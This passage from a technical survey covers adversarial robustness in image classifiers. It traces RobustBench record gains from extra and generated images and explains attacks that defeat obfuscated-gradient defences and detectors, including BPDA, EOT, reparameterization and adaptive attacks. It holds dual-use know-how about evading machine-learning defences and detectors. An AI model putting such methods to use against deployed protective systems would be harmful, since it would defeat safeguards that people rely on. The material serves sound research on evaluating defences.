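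This comparison is a little unfair to the newer methods, because the 57.14% came from a WideResNet-70-16 and five of its six successors used smaller networks. A fairer test is to follow one architecture. For a WideResNet-34-10 trained on the original images alone, the best score on RobustBench rose from 44.04% in 2017 to 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. Better methods added 14 points without any new images, nearly half of the total rise in the record. But 12 of those points came by 2020, and Rice and colleagues showed that part of the early gain came from stopping training at the right time.

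Research on the original images has continued. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that removing hard images from the 50,000 used in training raised robust accuracy on the test set. The paper ranked the images by how often the network got them wrong as it learned. The hardest were atypical, and in adversarial training the network could fit them only by memorizing their labels. Robust overfitting began just as the network started to fit these hard images.

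Choosing a cut-off for removing images is difficult, so Lee and colleagues kept them all and softened each label by an amount that depends on the image's difficulty. Their result also suggests that extra images help so much partly because a network trained on millions of images has less opportunity to memorize any of them.

### Extra photographs

Carmon and colleagues raised the record to 59.53% in 2019 with *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Unlabeled photographs are plentiful, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way can label them, though some labels will be wrong. Adversarial training can then use these photographs along with the original ones. Croce and colleagues reported that many later entries with extra data used the collection Carmon and colleagues had assembled, and that extra data gave "a clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy.

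The best measure of that advantage comes from two WideResNet-70-16 networks in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (October 2020). The one trained on the original images scored 57.14% under attack and 85.29% on unaltered images, while the one trained with extra photographs scored 65.87% and 91.10%. The extra photographs therefore raised robust accuracy by close to nine points, about nine times the gain from all later work on the original images.

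### Generated images

Suitable photographs are limited, but an image generator can produce as many new images as a researcher's computing power allows. Most of the generators behind the recent records are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images a little at a time and can then start from pure noise and gradually produce a new image. These generators learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, so RobustBench lists the resulting classifiers as using no extra data.

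Two 2021 papers established training with generated images on the leaderboard. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used one million generated images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal and colleagues, used 100 million. Gowal and colleagues' best network reached 66.10% robust accuracy, less than half a point behind the record set with real photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained networks on 20 or 50 million images from a newer generator. They reached 70.69%, the first record in the series set with generated images. The following table lists the robust accuracies from these papers by network.

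| Network | 1 million images (2021) | 100 million images (2021) | Newer generator (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66 | 58.50 | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73 | 63.38 | 67.31 (20 million) |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 66.10 | 70.69 (50 million) |

PreActResNet-18, by far the smallest of these networks, scored 58.50% when trained with 100 million generated images. This is slightly above the leaderboard's best result for any network trained on the original images alone.

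Using a hundred times as many images raised the WideResNet-28-10's score by 2.7 points. Moving to the newer generator added another 3.9 points with only a fifth as many images, so the quality of the images evidently mattered more than their number. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues also used larger batches and trained for longer. In 2024 another group changed the loss and raised the architecture's score to 67.73%, seven points above its March 2021 level.

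Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, ran a more controlled experiment. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and learns how the patches bear on one another. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer several times with the same settings, changing only the share of generated images in the training data, and tested it with 40-step PGD:

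| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 10% | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

The gain from the first row to the fourth is 17 points, which probably overstates how much generated images would help a carefully trained network. Wu and colleagues always tested the final weights instead of stopping early, and a network that trains on the same 50,000 images a thousand times is likely to suffer badly from robust overfitting. Transformers also tend to need more data than convolutional networks, and the clean accuracy of 77% in the first row suggests that this one had far too little.

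The last row is perhaps more surprising, since a network trained without any original images scored only 0.2 points lower than one trained on the best mixture. Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar with a WideResNet trained only on generated images. It reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record a year earlier.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that classifiers trained on higher-quality generated images had a lower loss under attack for the same amount of computation. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score that compares the statistics of features a neural network extracts from generated and real images. A lower score means a closer match. EDM, a 2022 diffusion model that Wang and colleagues had used for the 2023 record, scores 35.54 with five steps of noise removal and 1.82 with twenty. Bartoldson and colleagues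 added a technique called discriminator guidance to EDM, which lowered the score to 1.65, and generated 300 million images with it.

Researchers built these generators to make better pictures, and research on adversarial examples benefited. Specialists in robustness still had to recognize that generated images would help and work out how to mix them into the training data. But judging by the leaderboard, if progress in image generation had stopped in 2021, the record would be several points lower, however hard the specialists had worked. The record therefore reflects progress in image generation as well as work on robustness.

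### Larger networks and weight averaging

Larger networks also helped if they had enough images to learn from. A WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million weights and a WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million. With the same number of generated images, the larger one did 3.5 points better in the first column of the 2021 results and 2.7 points better in the second. In the October 2020 paper, a WideResNet-34-20 trained on only the original data scored 56.82%, and the much deeper WideResNet-70-16 scored just 0.3 points more. With extra photographs, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 3.1 points.

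The total gain can't be divided between size and data, because a large network is of little use on 50,000 images and a small one gets less out of 100 million. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed that a smaller network can make better use of the same amount of computation. With the same training compute as the 70.69% record, they trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has only 79 million weights, on more images, and it scored 71.59%.

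Most of the recent leaders also use weight averaging. During training the weights $\theta$ jump about a little from one step to the next, as each batch pulls them in a slightly different direction. The trainer keeps a second set, $\bar\theta$, and updates it after every step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

Bartoldson and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.995, so the average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. The final classifier uses $\bar\theta$, in which much of the fluctuation between steps has cancelled out. One pair of RobustBench entries isolates the effect of averaging. Both entries come from a single paper and use the same architecture and extra data, and the paper reported 61.56% without averaging and 62.54% with it. One pair is weak evidence for the size of the gain, but averaging requires almost no extra computation.

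Recent changes to the architecture or the loss have produced smaller gains. In 2023 a redesigned WideResNet beat the ordinary one by 0.4 points, with both trained on 50 million generated images, and the new loss of 2024 added the same amount on the WideResNet-28-10. Wu and colleagues replaced the WideResNet-70-16 with a transformer a third of its size and gained 0.6 points with the same images and number of epochs. They write that earlier work on losses and architectures had ignored the data and left robust accuracy stagnant.

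The rise from 71.07% to 73.71% in April 2024 came from combining several of these ingredients. Bartoldson and colleagues used a better generator, six times as many generated images and a larger network than Wang and colleagues, and they trained the network about five times as long. The discussion of compute covers how they chose that combination and what it implies about the compute needed for further gains.

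### Why the record has stood still since 2024

A record can stand because everyone who tries to beat it fails, or because people stop trying. The dates of the RobustBench entries help to tell these apart. Sorted by the year of the conference, journal or preprint that the table lists, the 98 robust entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fall as follows:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to July) |
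|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1 | 18 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The leaderboard record has not risen since April 2024, but for most of that time nobody has submitted a classifier. The last few entries came later in 2024 and fell short of the record.

More submissions did not reliably bring more progress. The 40 entries of 2021 and 2022 raised the overall record by only 0.7 points, while the 14 entries of 2023 and 2024 raised it by 7.2. The overall record understates the earlier progress, because in 2021 generated images raised the best score without outside photographs from 57.14% to 66.10%. A handful of papers account for the large gains, and most entries fell well short of the record at the time.

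At least one model outside the leaderboard has scored higher. After their experiments with mixtures, Wu and colleagues trained a larger transformer, with 302 million weights, on the 50 million generated images from Wang and colleagues. It scored 72.17% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. After 10,000 epochs it scored 74.97% (one of their tables has 74.94%) and reached 95.76% on unaltered images. That beat the official record by 1.3 points in robust accuracy and 2.1 points in clean accuracy, although it used only a sixth as many generated images, from an older generator.

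Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and their classifier does not appear in the April 2026 table, so the organizers have not independently checked the figure. Outsiders also haven't tested the classifier with attacks designed for it. But the score is credible because the method is TRADES with a standard transformer and has no unusual component likely to disable gradients. If the score holds up, robust accuracy can exceed 73.71%. Wu and colleagues expected an even higher score with the images used by Bartoldson and colleagues, which were not available to them.

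Research on adversarial training has continued since then, often at a much smaller scale. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small component that rescales a network's internal signals. With a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the component raised the AutoAttack score of plain adversarial training from 44.28% to 47.28%. The improved score is more than 26 points below the record and about 5 points below a 2022 leaderboard entry with the same architecture and no extra images. Gonçalves and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs on the original images, which allows a fair comparison between components but was very unlikely to produce a record.

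Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, also worked with networks no larger than WideResNet-34-10. They aimed to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, they found that, surprisingly, attacks changed the scores less on images the network then misclassified than on those it still classified correctly. They concluded that training already pushes too hard to keep scores unchanged on difficult images, and that the real problem is the position of the boundary between classes. This insight might eventually help a large network too, but testing that would require funding a larger training run.

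The amount of computing required is a plausible reason for the lack of challengers. Wu and colleagues warn that it could put their results out of reach for groups with fewer resources. Taking first place now requires generating hundreds of millions of images or training for thousands of epochs, for a gain of perhaps one point. The dates on the leaderboard do not show whether researchers were put off by these computing demands, lost interest in the benchmark or doubted that much more improvement was possible.

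### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many. At the same budget of 8/255, the best score on RobustBench was 28.42% in 2019 and 36.88% in October 2020, both with outside data. Wang and colleagues raised it to 42.66% in 2023 with 50 million generated images, which was still the highest score in April 2026. With only the original images, the best score rose from 30.03% in 2020 to 32.52% in 2024. New methods have raised scores a little more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but additional images again made the larger difference.

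The CIFAR-100 record has stood for a year longer than the CIFAR-10 record, partly because Bartoldson and colleagues ran their large experiments only on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues later reported a higher score on CIFAR-100, 44.07% with a transformer, but this result also comes from their own AutoAttack run and is not on the leaderboard.

For ImageNet, a much larger set of higher-resolution photographs, the organizers use a smaller budget of 4/255. The leaderboard had six ImageNet entries in 2021, and Bunzel counted 30 in 2026, with an average robust accuracy of 46.7%. That is about nine points higher than the best ImageNet network of Rice and colleagues reached in 2020, which was 37.3% in a PGD test that was probably easier than AutoAttack. Because the average covers entries from several years, it cannot show whether progress has recently slowed.

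Wu and colleagues point out that the leading ImageNet entries are transformers, while WideResNets dominated the smaller datasets. They took this as a sign that transformers do better when they have enough images, and their own CIFAR-10 results support this. It is also a reason not to generalize from the plateau on CIFAR-10 to adversarial training as a whole. The number of images limits training less on larger datasets, and the architectures that benefit most from more images were adopted late on CIFAR-10.

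## Obfuscated gradients and the defences of 2018

Each of RobustBench's three entry conditions excludes a kind of defence that researchers broke in 2018. The inventors had reported high robust accuracy, and some had tried to attack their own defences. But most of these defences only made adversarial examples hard to find by following a gradient, without removing them.

### Defensive distillation

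The same thing had already happened with defensive distillation. A classifier turns its scores $z$ into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, and distillation adds a temperature $T$ to it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as soft labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. The second network classifies new images at temperature 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that this cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5% and shrank the gradients the attack relied on by a factor of $10^{30}$.

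Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the vanishing gradient to the size of the network's scores. During training the softmax divides every score by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make its scores about 100 times larger. In their copy of the defence, the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. At temperature 1 the softmax uses these large scores undivided. If the correct class leads another class by 5, the other class gets $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of the correct class's probability, but if it leads by 500, the other class gets only $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

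Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, the attack made the distilled network give 96.4% of handwritten digits a wrong label of the attacker's choice, changing only 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, but the comparison is a little unfair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

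A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. An older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the size of the change their own attack needed was unrelated to the temperature (correlation −0.05). Higher temperatures had weakened the older attack without making the networks more robust. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a modified version of the defence, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original.

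### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject attacked images rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some were extra networks trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. Others used statistics of the pixels or of the classifier's internal signals, or checked whether blurring the image or randomly changing the network altered the classifier's answer.

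Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector and just used a stronger attack. One caught 99% of images made with simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

Attackers who knew how the detectors worked could evade all ten. To attack some of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever the detector flags an input. They then ran an ordinary attack that targeted one of the other ten classes.

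One detector found a real difference between attacked and ordinary handwritten digits in MNIST, but the difference came from the images' black borders. The border pixels are almost always zero, and the attacks had brightened them slightly. The same test found no difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

The best of the ten detectors used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The detector ran each image through the network 30 times and rejected it if the answers varied too much. The merged-function attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. Carlini and Wagner then took several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for a single change that fooled all of them. This evaded the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times as large as for an undefended network,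 but it was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector "not completely broken".

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Researchers already used "gradient masking" for any defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes masking inevitable. They found three causes and developed an attack for each.

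Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes an operation that has no useful derivative. For example, thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each brightness value between 0 and 1 with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Just above 0.70, the seventh digit changes to one, and the gradient is undefined at that jump.

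The matching attack is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards to get the classifier's answer, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient backwards. If $g$ is the operation, $s$ a smooth function close to it, and $f$ the rest of the classifier, then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx J_s(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)},$$

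where $J_s$ is the table of derivatives of $s$. Many defences clean up the image before classifying it and change it only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$. The stand-in can then be the identity, which returns its input unchanged, and $J_s$ drops out:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses it to change the original one.

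A toy example with three pixel values shows how this works. The defence rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 16, in the hope of erasing small changes. The classifier then computes the lead of the correct class over its rival from the rounded values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$:

$$\text{lead} = -v_1 + 2v_2 + v_3 - 308.$$

The classifier is wrong when the lead is negative. Ordinary PGD gets nowhere, because a tiny change in a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value. The gradient is zero, its sign is zero, and the image doesn't move. With BPDA the attacker pretends that rounding does nothing and obtains the gradient $(-1, 2, 1)$. To reduce the lead, the attacker raises the first value and lowers the other two, here by 2 per step within a budget of 8:

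| Step | Pixel values | After rounding | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117, 203, 61 | 112, 208, 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 119, 201, 59 | 112, 208, 64 | 60 |
| 2 | 121, 199, 57 | 128, 192, 64 | 12 |
| 3 | 123, 197, 55 | 128, 192, 48 | −4 |

The first step has no visible effect, but it brings the values closer to the points where their rounded values jump. After three steps the classifier is wrong, although no value has changed by more than 6.

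The forward pass has to use the real defence. Without the rounding, the lead would start at 42 and still be 10 after the attacker had used the whole budget, so someone who left the rounding out of both passes would conclude that the attack had failed. In a deep network the gradient also varies with the input, so the attacker needs to compute it at the image the classifier receives. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes was much less effective against some defences and useless against others.

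Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a row of values that each rise gradually with the pixel value as the stand-in for thermometer encoding. For a pixel value of 0.66, the row is 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each value up gives the real code, which is six ones and four zeros. Buckman and colleagues had measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone, and BPDA reduced it to 0%.

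They had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network could not withstand this stronger attack because it had trained against a weak one designed for the encoded images.

The identity stand-in also defeats defences based on JPEG compression, which involves rounding. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues implement this attack in a few lines of code. The forward function compresses and decompresses the image, and the backward function passes the gradient through unchanged.

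### Stochastic gradients and expectation over transformation

A defence that changes the image or the network at random produces a different gradient each time. An attacker who uses one of these gradients targets only one random version of the classifier, and the next version may still classify the altered image correctly. Xie and colleagues designed such a defence for ImageNet. It enlarges the 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, and fills the rest with zeros.

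Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average over the random choices. If $t$ is a transformation that the defence draws at random from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from $k$ samples:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

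The random-resizing defence chooses from 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had attacked a small fixed set of them, which left 32.8% accuracy, and considered an attack on many more computationally impossible. Their attack had found changes that worked only for that set. Expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't need to go through every combination, because a few new samples at each step are enough to find a useful direction for changing the image. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

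They also reported breaking stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals and is more likely to keep the strong ones. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) corrected this result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explaining that when Carlini rebuilt the defence, he left out the original's averaging of the network's output over many random runs. Without the averaging, clean accuracy fell, and he restored it by doubling the number of signals drawn for keeping, which weakened the defence.

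The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version of the pruning defence, producing the chosen wrong label for fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made for the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time, which gave Dhillon and Carlini the idea for a new attack. They used BPDA, keeping the pruning in the forward pass but omitting it from the backward pass, and this reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

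The 2018 conclusion about the defence was therefore correct, but for two years the published attack did not support it. Dhillon, who had led the work on the defence, and Carlini found the error only because both groups had released their code. They also warn that BPDA follows an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack worse.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients and reparameterization

Some defences run the image through a long loop of calculations before classifying it. To differentiate through the loop, an attacker multiplies the derivatives of all its steps, and the gradient can become too small or too large to use. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, about $10^{-30}$ of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

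Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, has a loop of this kind. It uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. For each input image, the defence searches for the $z$ whose generated image is closest to it, then classifies the generated image instead. The generator is meant to produce only natural-looking images, so the attacker's change should disappear.

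Reparameterization avoids the loop by changing the variable that the attacker adjusts. Let $g$ be the defence's clean-up loop. The attacker looks for a smooth function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \ \text{ for all } z.$$

The attacker then searches over $z$ and needs gradients only through $f(h(z))$. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can serve as $h$, because an image that the generator has produced is already its own closest match. With $x$ as the image under attack, Athalye and colleagues minimized

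$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where the first term keeps the new image close to the old one, $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer, and $c$ balances the two. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images for every digit they attacked, and the changes had to be only about 1.5 times as large as for an undefended classifier.

This attack would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN. In practice the search for the closest image is imperfect and slightly changes even the generator's own images, which is often enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and could reduce accuracy only to 55%. The robustness that remained came from the flaw in the search, so it is a poor reason to trust the defence.

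### The nine defences of ICLR 2018

These three attacks come from a survey of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and tested each defence against the kind of attacker its paper had specified. The l2 budgets in the table are Euclidean distances averaged over the pixels.

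| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset and budget | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0 |
| Detector based on distances between neighbouring images | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (l-infinity) | 5 |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | shattered | ImageNet, 0.005 (l2) | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0 (0.1 after the erratum) |
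| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0 |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (l-infinity) | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST, 0.005 (l2) | 55 |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (l-infinity) | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10, 0.015 (l-infinity) | 15 |

Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues counted six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Three of the broken defences were also published in combination with adversarial training, but the table gives their accuracy without it.

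Including the neighbour-distance detector is slightly unfair, since its inventors said they had not intended it as a defence. But they had attacked it themselves, without any success. Athalye and colleagues defeated it without targeting the detector, using adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

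PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby. Its inventors had reported 46% accuracy and had ruled out an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoided both problems because it did not need to compute a gradient through this replacement step. Athalye and colleagues also reject computing time as a defence, arguing that a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

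### Why adversarial training survived

The 47% robust accuracy for adversarial training is close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported. Their network is an ordinary classifier with no input preprocessing, so an attacker can compute its gradients directly, and those gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

Training with a one-step attack can end in catastrophic overfitting, but masked gradients are much less likely to defeat PGD with several steps and a random start. Adversarial training still doesn't rule out masked gradients in general. The thermometer network was adversarially trained, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%.

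Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on adversarial examples made for a first one, survived in a weaker sense. Its claims stood because its inventors had tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget. The network of Mądry and colleagues exceeds 70% at that budget.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

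1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. Several small steps should do at least as well as a single large one, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks, which don't use the classifier's gradients, do better than white-box attacks. Extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget don't succeed on every image. With no limit on the changes, no classifier should hold out.
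4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
5. A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

Several of the ICLR papers' own results showed such signs. Adversarial examples made for another network reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. Samangouei and colleagues had attacked Defense-GAN with no limit on the size of the change, and fooled its strongest version less than 5% of the time. AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack automatically checks for the second sign.

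Some researchers soon began to treat the absence of all five signs on the list as evidence that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did this and gives a counterexample.

The counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its inventors had found none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a network on 100 classes of ImageNet with and without noise in the weights, and then attacked it with 10-step PGD and with a version that averages 25 gradients at each step, as EOT prescribes. The figures are accuracies in percent:

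| Budget (l-infinity) | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| 4/255 | 50.94 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

The noise appears to add 5 to 10 points of robust accuracy under plain PGD, but under EOT the noisy network does worse than the one without noise. The noise probably passed the checklist because it slows an attack down without stopping it. At the smaller budget, the noisy network's accuracy was 77.60% under one-step FGSM and 70.26% under plain PGD, so it did not show the first sign of obfuscated gradients, a one-step attack that is stronger than an iterative one.

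Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks but concede that some obfuscated gradients may still go undetected. Athalye and colleagues had already gone beyond a checklist, asking that every paper proposing a defence include an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. If the defender changes the defence in response, the attacker has to start again with the new version.

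## Adaptive attacks on later defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no researchers who proposed defences tested them with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They also broke all thirteen defences they chose from leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

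The researchers had looked for defences that illustrated different ideas, and they reported on all thirteen, including some that turned out to fail in similar ways. Because they hand-picked the sample, it can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail in general. But expert reviewers had accepted all thirteen papers, and the developers of twelve of the defences agreed that the new attack worked. Those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

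### k-winners-take-all

Most networks apply a simple function to the outputs of each layer, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced this function with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. In their strongest version, $k$ was a tenth of the layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly. Xiao and colleagues intended this, writing that their function "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient".

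They reported that a small network, ResNet-18, had 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. They also tried adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack possible without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such examples usually succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

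Over 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then changed an image by up to 0.1% in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The gap stayed flat for a short stretch, jumped, and stayed flat again. A gradient gives only the slope of the flat stretch where it is computed, so it can't be used to predict the next jump.

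They got around this by estimating the slope over a wider area. A standard estimate of this kind uses $M/2$ random changes $\delta_j$, each with a typical size of $\sigma$ per pixel value:

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j.$$

If the loss is higher at $x+\delta_j$ than at $x-\delta_j$, the gradient estimate moves towards $\delta_j$. Comparing points far enough apart can show which way the loss rises overall, even where its local slope does not. The attack used 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps, with $\sigma$ equal to the budget of 8/255. It reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 13.1% to 0% and the adversarially trained network's from 50.0% to 0.16%.

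A ResNet-18 with ordinary layers keeps more than 40% robust accuracy after adversarial training, so this defence removed the robustness that training would otherwise have given. The jumps hindered the attack used in training, just as they hindered the one used in testing. The training attack therefore rarely found the damaging changes, and the network never learned to resist them.

### A detector based on added noise

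Roth and colleagues proposed a detector in *The Odds are Odd* (2019). They assumed that random noise disturbs the classifier's scores more on an attacked image than on an ordinary one. For each rival class $i$, let $\ell_i(x) = z_y(x) - z_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$. The detector measures how much the lead shrinks, on average, after it adds noise $\eta$:

$$D_i(x) = \ell_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

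The defence rejects the image if the drop exceeds a threshold for any rival class. Roth and colleagues reported that it detected 71.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget, and they had tested it against PGD combined with EOT, which averages over the noise.

Some invented numbers show why the usual attacks set it off:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
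| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Attacked with PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Attacked with the smallest successful change | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Attacked with PGD and EOT | 40 | 30 | 10 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier misclassifies the image, which makes the wrong class's lead abnormally large. A minimum-perturbation attack stops at the decision boundary, where a little noise reverses the prediction. Adding expectation over transformation (EOT) to PGD makes the wrong prediction survive noise but leaves the lead abnormally large.

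A successful attack needs an ordinary lead that shrinks by an ordinary amount. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took an unaltered image $x_t$ of another class and looked for a permitted change that would make the classifier give the attacked image $x'$ the same scores:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

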